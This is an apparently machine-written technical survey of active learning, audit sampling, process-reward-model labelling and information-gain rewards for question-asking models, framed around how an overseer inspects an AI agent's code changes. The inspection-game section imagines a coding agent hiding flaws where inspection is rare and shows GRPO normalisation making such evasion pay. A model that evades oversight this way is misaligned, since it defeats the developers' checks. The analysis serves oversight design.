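BALD is the expected information gain about the model's parameters from learning a case's label. Calculating it directly would mean updating the parameters for every possible label of every case in the pool. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. The expected gain equals the average amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label, which can be calculated using only predictions from the current versions of the model.

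Expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001, applies the value of information to labels. Let *R*(𝒟) be the total loss the model expects over the whole pool after training on 𝒟. The score is the drop in that loss, averaged over the labels the case might turn out to have:

$$\mathrm{EER}(x)=R(\mathcal{D})-\sum_y p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\,R\big(\mathcal{D}\cup\{(x,y)\}\big).$$

Suppose an overseer doesn't know whether changes that use an old file format are bad, or whether changes that skip a certain lock are. Each kind has an even chance of being bad, and one label would settle it for every change of that kind. The pool holds 2 changes of the first kind and 200 of the second. Uncertainty sampling and BALD both score any of these changes at 1 bit. But a label on an old-format change prevents one expected mistake, while a label on a lock change prevents 100, so expected error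 reduction picks the lock change.

This method chooses better but requires more computation. With 10,000 unlabelled changes and two possible verdicts, the formula requires 20,000 retrainings before each label. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (2022) calls this infeasible for deep networks and instead estimates a label's effect by sampling plausible versions of the model. Konyushkova, Sznitman and Fua (2017), in *Learning Active Learning from Data*, avoided the repeated calculation by training a second model to predict how much a label would reduce the error. The method is also hard to apply because, as Houlsby and colleagues note, developers may not know in advance what losses or mix of cases the model will face.

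Experts usually receive cases in batches, which creates a further problem. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), Houlsby and colleagues meant BALD to pick one case at a time, with retraining after each label, but people usually take a whole batch of top-scoring cases. In the example above, a batch of ten could be all lock changes, and nine of those labels would be wasted.

### Random audits and targeted audits

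The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to choose its audits in yearly batches. It wants to recover unpaid tax through them, and it must also use them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. A recent estimate put the gap at $441 billion.

The IRS runs a separate programme for each purpose. The National Research Program audits roughly 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within categories of taxpayer, and examines them almost line by line. Operational audits target returns that a risk model rates as likely to need a large correction. The IRS trains this model only on the random audits and leaves operational audits out of its estimate of under-reported individual income. This protects the model and the estimate from a biased sample, but neither uses what the operational audits found.

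Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both find large corrections to tax returns and estimate the average correction across all returns, including those not audited. They treated the task as a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses among options and sees the reward only for those it chose. Each return was an option, and its reward was the correction in dollars after an audit. Since the returns differ every year, the policy could learn only through a shared model that predicts the correction from 500 items of information on the return.

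### What a model misses when it picks its own data

A small example shows why the second purpose conflicts with the first. An overseer flags 100 of 1,000 code changes as risky. Of the 85 changes that are actually bad, it flags 40 and misses 45. The overseer wrongly assumes that only 1% of unflagged changes are bad. An expert can check 100 changes.

If the expert checks all the flagged changes, they find 40 bad ones. The overseer adds its guess of 9 for the unflagged changes and estimates a total of 49. The new labels don't contradict that guess. If the overseer retrains on them and keeps choosing the same way each week, it will keep missing the other 45.

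Now suppose the expert checks a random 80 of the flagged changes and a random 20 of the others. On average they find 32 bad changes in the first group and 1 in the second. The same weighting that corrected for incomplete records works here, with a weight of 1.25 for each flagged change and 45 for each of the others. The estimate is 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 45 = 85, which is correct.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If case *i* has reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and enters the sample *S* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the estimated total is

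$$\hat{T}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{r_i}{p_i},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{T}]=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{p_i}=\sum_i r_i.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is right on average whatever they are, as long as none of them is zero. But each case adds *r*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the variance, which becomes very large when *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is small. In about 35% of weeks, the 20 unflagged changes would include no bad ones and the estimate would be about 40, and with two bad ones it would be about 130.

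| How the expert spends 100 checks | Bad changes found | Average estimate (truth: 85) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 40 | 49 | 0 |
| 80 flagged, 20 others | 33 | 85 | 43 |
| 50 flagged, 50 others | 22.5 | 85 | 27 |
| 100 at random from all 1,000 | 8.5 | 85 | 26 |

The even split is nearly as precise as a fully random sample and finds more than twice as many bad changes. The first plan always gives a wrong estimate, though it looks the most reliable because that estimate never varies.

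### Revenue against accuracy

Henderson and colleagues built a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling on the same estimator. It first predicts the correction for every return and audits those with the highest predictions outright. It then groups the remaining returns into bins by predicted correction. For each of the *m* audits left, it draws a bin *h* with probability π<sub>*h*</sub>, which is higher for riskier bins, and then picks a return at random from the *N*<sub>*h*</sub> returns inside it. Each of these returns has a known probability of an audit,

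$$p=\frac{m\,\pi_h}{N_h},$$

so the estimator can weight it correctly. One setting controls how strongly the draws favour risky bins, and another guarantees every bin a minimum share of them.

They tested the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, because only that data included the true correction for every return. Each year the policy could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. Results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 relied on audits from 2006, and the first two years' choices were random. They repeated each experiment on 20 subsets of the data.

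For comparison, a greedy policy audited the 600 returns with the highest predictions. An optimistic policy added a bonus for uncertain predictions, and an ε-greedy policy made about 10% of its choices at random. All three used the prediction model to estimate the population average. The researchers also tried estimating it from the random ε-greedy audits alone.

| Policy | Revenue found | Bias of estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Audits finding under $200 |
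|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy, estimate from random audits | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring accuracy | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
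| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

All the targeted policies found more than three times as much revenue as random audits, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied widely. Both versions in the table spent 80% of the budget on the returns with the highest predictions, which left 120 audits to represent all the others. If a bin of 5,000 returns received the minimum share of 2.5% of those 120, it would get three audits on average, and each would represent about 1,667 returns.

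Adaptive Bin Sampling performs worse on root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, than the paper's emphasis on unbiased estimates suggests. In a typical year, the biased ε-greedy estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from either version of Adaptive Bin Sampling or from 600 random audits. This is partly because the prediction model learns from earlier years, while Adaptive Bin Sampling estimates each year separately. The argument for Adaptive Bin Sampling is that a tax authority using the ε-greedy policy would not know how large its bias was. The researchers could measure the 6.1% bias only because they knew the answer for every return.

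The optimistic policy selected more high-income returns than the greedy one without finding more revenue. Prediction errors were larger at high incomes, and neither the optimistic policy nor uncertainty sampling can separate errors caused by too little data on these returns from errors caused by the wide variation in their corrections.

The greedy policy did surprisingly well on revenue although it never explored on purpose. Henderson and colleagues suggest that its noisy predictions and the changing mix of returns made it explore by accident, and warn that this may not be enough with a larger population and budget. Their test population was far smaller than the real one, which is about 140 million returns.

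### Weights for measuring and weights for training

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for the usual case in active learning, where a policy picks one case at a time and never picks the same case twice. If the pool has *N* cases and *M* of them get labels, the *m*-th label gets the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

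where *q*<sub>*m*</sub> is the probability with which the policy picked that case at that step. If it picks at random, *q*<sub>*m*</sub> = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. A rule such as BALD always takes the top score, which gives every other case a probability of zero. To use the weights, developers can make such a rule pick a random case a small fraction of the time.

These weights removed the bias when the researchers measured a finished model's error. Without them, the model looked worse than it was, because active learning had picked the hardest cases. In training, the weights helped linear regression but made a neural network slightly worse. A neural network tends to do better on its training data than on new data, so its training error understates its error on new data. Picking hard cases raises the training error, so the two biases partly cancel.

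This suggests using the weights to estimate how often an overseer is wrong, but not automatically using them to train it. The tax results also support training on all the audits. When Henderson and colleagues trained their model only on the randomly chosen audits, it found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less over the whole period. Experts still have to divide their time between labelling cases for training and labelling cases for testing.

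### Choosing which reasoning to label

AI developers face the same choice as tax auditors when they train process reward models, which grade each step of a worked solution instead of only its final answer. Labelling steps is slow. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people produced 1,085,590 step labels for 101,599 solutions to mathematics problems. After a first phase, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions with a wrong final answer that the current grader had scored highly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that active learning made the process 2.6 times more efficient. This rule targets the grader's confident mistakes, but it works only if the final answer is easy to check.

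Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used uncertainty instead, in a method called ActPRM. Their grader has many small output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network, and each head gives its own probability that a step is correct. With μ for the average of the heads and σ for their standard deviation, a step counts as uncertain if

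$$\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)<0.95\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma>0.005.$$

The first condition is uncertainty sampling, and the second tests for disagreement, as BALD does. Using both worked better than using either alone. A solution goes to the labeller if any step up to and including the first predicted error is uncertain. For example, suppose the averages for four steps are 0.99, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.60. The third step is the first predicted error, and the grader gives it only a 70% chance of being wrong, so the solution gets a label. The fourth step doesn't matter, because it builds on a step that is probably wrong.

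With labels for half of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM performed as well as training on the full labeled set. Its F1 score, which balances catching errors against passing sound solutions, was 0.673 on the ProcessBench benchmark. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower. With 62.5% of the labels, ActPRM reached 0.680.

Duan and colleagues then ran the grader over 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 for labelling, a saving of 47%, and training on them raised its score to 0.750, compared with 0.743 for the best earlier grader of similar size. They estimate that their labels cost a fifth as much to produce as the earlier grader's. Most of that difference comes from a cheaper way of producing each label rather than from selection, since labelling every solution would still have cost only about 38% as much as the earlier grader's labels.

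The labels also came from another AI model, QwQ-32B, which itself scored 0.816 on the benchmark. And if all the heads agree that a faulty step is correct, ActPRM never sends it for labeling. The overseer that left 45 bad changes unflagged has the same problem.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, guarded against this. They ran their grader several times on each solution and sent experts the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed most. They also sent a small share on which its verdicts were consistent, in case it was overconfident. After more than 40,000 expert annotations, their 32-billion-parameter grader scored 83.1 on their own test set, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. That comparison shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the choice of solutions contributed.

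The savings may be smaller for records of AI agents at work. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark on how people and AI controllers coordinate when systems fail, a model learned to identify the source of each failure. It needed 300 labelled records to reach a score of 0.65 when they were chosen by uncertainty sampling, compared with 400 when they were chosen at random.

Choosing the hardest cases can backfire when their labels are unreliable. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied labels that mark a step as correct if at least one of 16 attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Solutions with the lowest success rates contained many steps that had succeeded only by luck. Training on these solutions worked less well than training on a quarter of the data, chosen to favour solutions with both right and wrong steps. When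 a score that favoured both this mixture and reliable labels was used to select the data, training on 10% of it worked as well as training on the full set. This reduced computation but not labelling, because the labels already existed.

### Paying for the labels that would change training

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, chose which problems to label during reinforcement learning. A model can train without any true answers by treating the most common answer in each group as correct. In their experiments on mathematics problems, this worked at first and then collapsed, because rewarding wrong majority answers made them more common. They therefore obtained true answers for 20% of the training problems.

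They measure a label's value by how far it would move the GRPO advantages. If *A* is the list of advantages under the true answer and *Ã* is the list under the majority answer, the score is the distance ‖*A* − *Ã*‖. Suppose five of eight attempts give one answer and three give another. If the five are right, the label changes nothing and the score is zero. If the three are right, every advantage changes sign. If all eight are wrong, the true advantages are all zero, and the score is half what it is when the three are right. A label is therefore most valuable when the majority is wrong and a minority is right.

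Nobody can calculate this score before seeing the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the second predicts the score. The model trains on majority answers that look reliable, gets true answers for cases with a large predicted score, and skips the rest. With the 20% budget, this consistently beat training on majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every true answer. The method applies the value of information to training, where the decision a label might change is a training update.

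### When the inspected party responds

Taxpayers react to how inspections are chosen, and so would a coding agent whose training reward depends on an overseer's verdict. Everything so far assumes that the cases don't react. Game theorists have studied such reactions since Melvin Dresher introduced the inspection game in the 1960s.

Suppose evading tax gains a person 1 if nobody audits them and costs them 4 if somebody does, while honesty gains and costs nothing. If the chance of an audit is *p*, evasion brings on average

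$$(1-p)\cdot 1-p\cdot 4=1-5p.$$

This is zero at *p* = 0.2, and evasion pays only below that rate. In general, for a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the break-even rate is *G*/(*G* + *L*). *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) gives the same result for an employer and a worker: the employer should inspect with a probability equal to the worker's cost of effort divided by the wage. If the effort costs 1 and the wage is 5, that probability is again 0.2.

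In this game, if the inspector always audits, people stop evading and the audits are wasted, but if the inspector never audits, everyone evades. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, one side would always want to switch from any fixed pair of choices, so the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random.

A policy that sends audits where past audits found the most evasion breaks this rule. Suppose there are 200 taxpayers, half with business income and half with only wages, and enough money for 40 audits. Last year's audits found more evasion among the business owners, so the policy assigns all 40 to them. A business owner now has a 40% chance of an audit and would lose 1 on average by evading. A wage earner has no chance of an audit and gains 1 by evading. All 100 wage earners evade, while the audits of business owners find nothing. If the policy then moves all 40 audits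 to the wage earners and people expect the change, the business owners evade and the wage earners stop. If 41 audits were instead spread at random over all 200 people, everyone would lose on average by evading.

The random policy would look worse if judged by revenue, because it would find almost no evasion. An overseer rewarded for each problem it finds likewise has an incentive to stop inspecting places where its inspections deter problems.

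Equal inspection rates are right only if every target is equally tempting. The related field of security games covers how a defender should divide random patrols among targets of different value. Suppose a coding agent would gain 4 from hiding a flaw in the login code and 0.25 from hiding one in a help page, and would lose 4 if caught in either place. The agent breaks even, on average, when the overseer inspects the login code 50% of the time and the help page about 6% of the time. The overseer should therefore inspect the login code far more often, but still check the help page sometimes.

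Compliance also depends on whether the inspector can make a binding promise. Without one, some evasion has to remain, because an inspector who expected full compliance would stop auditing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which covers inspectors with a limited number of inspections over time, shows that an inspector who can commit to the random strategy gets full compliance as long as inspections remain, but nothing deters an agent that can tell the budget is gone. A developer can commit by fixing the inspection probabilities in software, and can keep the agent from seeing how many inspections are left.

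Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their model. They point out that deterrence needs some randomness, and that the minimum share for each bin gives every taxpayer some chance of an audit. But a small chance deters only if the penalty is large. At an audit rate of 5%, roughly the rate in their experiment, the loss from being caught must be 19 times the gain from evading, and at 1% it must be 99 times.

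Developers can set such a penalty directly in an AI agent's training reward, but GRPO may weaken it. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task evade, each has a 5% chance of being inspected, and the rewards are +1 for evading unseen, −19 for being caught and 0 for honest work. Evasion then averages a reward of 0, the same as honest work. In 81% of such groups nobody is caught, and each evading attempt gets an advantage of +0.94. In another 17% one attempt is caught and gets −2.47, but the other three still get +0.44 each. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the rare penalty much more than the common gain. Averaged over all outcomes, an evading attempt gets an advantage of about +0.7, so training would make evasion more likely. Without the division, the average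 would be zero, as developers intended.

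## Twenty Questions: rewarding questions by expected information gain

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something, such as an animal, and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Researchers use the game to train language models to gather information, because each question is an inspection whose result affects which question to ask next. Unlike a tax auditor, who chooses which cases get a true verdict, the questioner chooses what to ask about a single case.

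Rewarding the model only for naming the right animal would bring back the credit assignment problem. Several recent methods instead reward each question for its expected information gain. These methods don't need a record of which questions were good, but they do need a list of possible targets and a way to predict the answer to any question for each target.

### Updating beliefs after every answer

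The theory behind these methods is sequential Bayesian experimental design. It needs a prior *p*(θ), which is the probability of each hypothesis θ before any questions, and a likelihood *p*(*y* | θ, *x*), which is the chance of answer *y* to question *x* if θ is true. After each answer, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, or posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid x,y)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\,p(y\mid\theta',x)}.$$

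The posterior then becomes the prior for the next question.

Take eight equally likely animals: horse, cow, dog, cat, eagle, penguin, shark and salmon. The uncertainty starts at log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. "Is it a mammal?" splits the animals 4 to 4, so either answer leaves four of them, or 2 bits, and the gain is 1 bit. "Is it a shark?" splits them 1 to 7. A yes gains all 3 bits but happens only one time in eight, while a no leaves seven animals and gains 0.19 bits. The expected gain is

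$$\tfrac18\times 3+\tfrac78\times 0.193\approx 0.54\text{ bits}.$$

Answers can also be unreliable. By the symmetry that Houlsby and colleagues used for BALD, expected information gain equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the animal:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H[p(y\mid x)]-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H[p(y\mid\theta,x)].$$

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the animal were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
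|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it a shark? | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Is it a mammal? (one answer in ten is wrong) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Is it cute? (even odds for every animal) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An error rate of 10% is enough to make the best question slightly worse than a reliable guess at a single animal.

These calculations are quick with eight animals but slow in most real problems. The questioner has to repeat them after every answer, because each answer changes the posterior. For each candidate question, it must average over hypotheses and answers, and each term in that average contains *p*(*y* | *x*), which is itself an average over all the hypotheses. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, give the example of a survey of political opinions that adapts to each person's answers. Long pauses between questions would make such a survey unusable.

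Planning several questions together is harder still, because the averages nest inside one another. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that with *n* samples and *T* questions, the error shrinks only as *n*<sup>−1/(*T*+1)</sup>. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples for three questions and about two million times as many for twenty.

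### Why the gains add up

Let *H*<sub>*t*</sub> be the uncertainty after *t* answers. Over a game of *T* questions,

$$H_0-H_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_{t-1}-H_t),$$

because all the terms in between cancel. Before question *t*, the average of *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub> over the possible answers is that question's expected information gain. Averaging over whole games therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H_0-H_T]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{EIG}(x_t;h_{t-1})\Big],$$

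where *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the history of questions and answers before question *t*.

Foster and colleagues also write the total in a form that needs no posteriors. If each answer depends only on the hypothesis and the question, the probability of a whole history under θ is a product of likelihoods. Its overall probability is a product of the predictions made before each answer. The logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

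$$\log\frac{p(h_T\mid\theta)}{p(h_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid\theta,x_t)}{p(y_t\mid h_{t-1},x_t)}.$$

Averaging the left side gives the total expected gain, and averaging each term on the right gives one question's expected gain. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to split an experiment's gain at any point into the gain so far and the expected gain from the rest.

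A trainer can therefore reward each question separately, and the rewards will add up to the total that the questioner should maximize, as long as later rewards are not discounted. But a policy that takes the largest gain at each step may not have the largest total. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with cutting a line into three equal pieces. A policy that looks only one step ahead first cuts the line in the middle and then has to halve one of the pieces, whereas the best cuts are at one third and two thirds.

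### Moving the calculation into training

In Deep Adaptive Design, Foster and colleagues amortize the calculation by training a neural network that takes the history and outputs the next experiment within milliseconds. In each simulated episode, they draw a hypothesis θ<sub>0</sub> from the prior, let the network choose experiments, and generate results as if θ<sub>0</sub> were true. They then adjust the network to increase the information gained over the whole episode.

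The difficulty is *p*(*h*<sub>*T*</sub>), the probability of the history averaged over every possible hypothesis. They estimate it with θ<sub>0</sub> and *L* other hypotheses drawn from the prior. These others are contrastive samples, the alternatives from which the experiments must distinguish the truth. The resulting objective is sequential prior contrastive estimation, or sPCE:

$$\mathrm{sPCE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(h_T\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(h_T\mid\theta_\ell)}\right].$$

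Suppose there are seven contrastive samples, answers are reliable, and the history fits only θ<sub>0</sub> and one other hypothesis. The denominator is then 2/8 and the score is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the history fits only θ<sub>0</sub>, the score is 3 bits, the highest possible with eight hypotheses. The score cannot exceed log(*L* + 1), so a small contrastive set understates the gain when there are many possibilities. The average sPCE score never exceeds the true gain, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*L*.

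This method needs gradients that pass through the experiment itself, so it cannot choose from a discrete set of options such as questions or files. Blau and colleagues removed that restriction with reinforcement learning. Their reward for step *t* is

$$r_t=\log\frac{S_{t-1}\,p(y_t\mid\theta_0,x_t)}{S_t},$$

where *S*<sub>*t*</sub> adds up the probability of all the answers so far under each of the *L* + 1 hypotheses. With reliable answers, it is simply the number of hypotheses that still fit. A question that cuts eight hypotheses to four earns 1 bit, and a second that cuts four to two earns another. Together they earn 2 bits, exactly the sPCE score for the episode.

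Blau and colleagues also trained a version that received the same total as a single reward at the end. The task was to locate two hidden signal sources on a plane with 30 measurements. They estimated a lower and an upper bound on each method's total information gain:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurements | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Best next measurement, calculated at every step | 7.77 | 7.80 |
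| Reinforcement learning, reward at the end | 9.79 | 9.90 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 10.97 | 12.38 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward at every step | 11.73 | 12.36 |

AFABench could not show whether more frequent rewards help, because the methods it compared also differed in other ways. Here the two versions had the same policy design and the same total reward, so the gap between 9.79 and 11.73 is good evidence that the timing of the reward matters. It is less clear from the table whether reinforcement learning beats Deep Adaptive Design, because their ranges overlap.

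### Questions in ordinary language

In these experiments, the researchers could write the hypotheses and likelihood as equations, but no equation gives the chance that an okapi "lives in forests". *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, without further training, to supply the hypotheses and likelihood. At each turn, the model lists possible targets, and the method discards those that contradict earlier answers. The model then proposes questions and estimates the answers for each remaining target. BED-LLM calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

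With GPT-4o and 100 target animals, this raised the success rate from 45% for direct prompting to 93%. When GPT-4o chose from the same kind of candidate list by its own judgement, it reached 70%, so the explicit calculation helped considerably. Discarding contradictory targets mattered even more, and without it the success rate fell to 25%. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. Allowing for unreliable answers also helped. On celebrities, GPT-4o scored 86% with the full formula and 64% with a version that counted only the uncertainty about the answer.

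All this calculation happens during the game. With 15 possible targets and 15 candidate questions, the model has to estimate 225 answers at each turn, one for each pairing of target and question, or 4,500 over twenty questions. It also has to produce and check the lists.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applies this work to training. Its method, Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG), trains a model with GRPO and combines two rewards. The first is a question's expected information gain, calculated much as in BED-LLM. The second is an outcome reward of 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question, counted over the question and the two that follow. The untrained model rarely guessed a specific target, so ASIG used only the outcome reward for the first half of training.

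On animals and plants, two categories absent from training, ASIG more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate but improved a 14-billion-parameter model's by only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points. Both models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. Hartmann and colleagues did not test the two rewards separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from information gain. The smaller model began making specific guesses earlier, which the outcome reward encourages directly.

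Another weakness of ASIG's reward is that it depends on possible targets and predicted answers supplied by the model being trained. If the model never lists an okapi as a possible target, no question is rewarded for separating okapis from giraffes. Each training update also changes the model's beliefs, which determine the reward, so the same question can earn a different reward later in training even though the game has not changed.

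### AR-BED: a fixed list and an outside model

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) kept the reward separate from the model being trained in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, which describes a method called Amortized Reasoning for Bayesian Experimental Design (AR-BED). They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, to reason in writing before asking a question. The hypotheses were a fixed list of 200 animals with equal prior probability. For any question, GPT-5, a much larger model, estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, no or maybe for each animal.

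They first had GPT-5 play 250 games with 100 of the animals as targets, then cut these games off at various points to get 1,200 unfinished ones. For each unfinished game, the small model made eight attempts at the next question. The reward *r*<sub>*t*</sub> for question *x*<sub>*t*</sub> was the question's expected information gain over the list, calculated as in the eight-animal example but with the probabilities updated for all earlier answers.

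GRPO compared the eight rewards and updated the model on both its reasoning and its question. Winning earned no separate reward. GPT-5's estimates could be stored and reused during training. The trained model needs neither the list nor GPT-5 when it plays.

Kriz and colleagues also tried rewarding realized information gain, which uses the actual target θ\* and the actual answer:

$$r_t^{\text{real}}=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid\theta^*,x_t)}{p(y_t\mid h_{t-1},x_t)}.$$

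If the targets come from the same distribution as the list, this has the same average as the expected reward but depends more on luck. In the eight-animal game, "Is it a mammal?" always earns 1 bit. "Is it a shark?" earns 3 bits in one game out of eight and 0.19 in the others. When the target is the shark, all eight attempts share that target, so the comparison favours the worse question. The expected reward averages over animals and answers before the comparison, so the mammal question always scores higher.

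Realized gain also becomes biased when the training targets cover only part of the list, as they did here. Suppose the list has all eight animals but only the four mammals are targets in training. "Is it a cat?" then has a realized gain of 0.89 bits on average, while "Is it a shark?" always has 0.19. Over the full list, both questions have an expected gain of 0.54 bits. Rewarding realized gain would therefore train the model to guess animals that are often targets in training.

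In the experiment, the model trained on expected gain solved 43.3% of animal games, compared with 34.0% for the model trained on realized gain. It also did better on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities, where it solved 17.3% compared with 23.3%. Each figure comes from 150 games, so the animal difference is about 1.7 standard errors and the celebrity difference about 1.3. The results lean towards expected gain but are not conclusive.

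Developers would also have to decide which uncertainty the reward should measure. In the game, the aim is to identify the animal, but an overseer may only need to accept or reject a change. Suppose a strange result has eight equally likely explanations, four harmless and four serious. A test that separates two harmless and two serious explanations from the other four earns 1 bit for narrowing down the explanation, yet it leaves the chance of a serious fault at 50%. Choudhury and colleagues similarly point out that different programs can produce the same output, so uncertainty about the output may be a better measure than uncertainty about the program's text. Developers could use the eight explanations to predict test results but reward only the reduction in uncertainty about whether to accept the change.

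### Results on familiar and unfamiliar categories

AR-BED solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories, although it had trained only on animals. It solved 40.7% of plant games, almost the same share as for animals. The test animals were never targets in training, but they were on the list of 200, so the reward covered them. Plants, celebrities and countries are therefore the better test of whether the skill transfers.

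Reasoning helped only after training. The untrained model solved fewer games in every category when it reasoned before each question. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning did better than the untrained model on animals but worse on plants.

Even the trained model played far from optimally. Identifying one of 200 equally likely animals takes 7.64 bits of information, which eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions can provide if the answers are reliable. AR-BED gained about 0.48 bits per question on average and failed to find the animal within twenty questions in more than half of its games.

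Kriz and colleagues compared AR-BED with their own runs of the two earlier methods:

| Cost | AR-BED | Earlier method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 38.9 seconds | 2,376 seconds (BED-LLM) | 61.1 |
| One training step | 47.3 seconds | 136.3 seconds (ASIG) | 2.9 |

AR-BED also solved more animal, plant and country games than either of the other two methods. On celebrities, it was about level with an ASIG model that reasoned before each question. AR-BED had an advantage because its reward drew on GPT-5's knowledge of animals, while the other two methods relied on the small model's own beliefs. The comparison shows that a strong outside model can make a better reward. But Kriz and colleagues left out ASIG's outcome reward to compare the information rewards alone, so the results don't show how the complete version of ASIG would have done. The times in the table also don't show what a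 developer would pay for GPT-5's estimates.

The size of the list mattered more for unfamiliar categories than for familiar ones. Doubling it from 100 to 200 animals raised the solve rate from 41.3% to 43.3% on animals and from 28.0% to 40.7% on plants. The model seems to have learned distinctions from the longer list that were also useful for plants.

### Looking two questions ahead

The basic AR-BED reward is myopic, since it counts only the next question's gain. Kriz and colleagues also tried adding the gains from later questions, each discounted by a factor γ:

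$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

They tested this on a language version of Cube-NM, a task that Schütz and colleagues designed to make greedy policies fail. This version has 32 possible diseases, three equally likely contexts with eight tests each, and one more test that reveals only the context. The reward for the context test is zero when *K* = 1, and γ times the gain from the test that follows when *K* = 2. The second reward is positive, but that alone does not make the context test the best first choice.

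A model with 0.6 billion parameters did learn to choose it. After training with the two-step reward, it picked the context test first almost every time, while the model with the one-step reward preferred a disease test. An exact Bayesian calculation then named the most likely disease from the results:

| Tests taken | Correct disease, one-step reward | Correct disease, two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
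| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The two-step model starts with no better than a random guess among 32 diseases, and an overseer trained this way might also look unproductive at first. There was only one training run for each reward, so the results do not show how reliably a model learns this.

In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped much less. Over three questions, the two-step reward yielded only about 0.017 bits more per question than the one-step reward. Looking ahead helped little because the questions that were better in the long run were only slightly better. When GPT-5 proposed four opening questions and simulated what followed, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over several questions only about 20% to 40% of the time in the first few turns. But choosing for the gain over two questions left about 26 possible animals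 after those two questions, compared with 28 when choosing for immediate gain alone.

### From the game to medical questioning

MediQ is a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before a multiple-choice medical question is answered. Hartmann and colleagues tested ASIG on it after training on ordinary Twenty Questions. Almost nothing transferred, with accuracy rising from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

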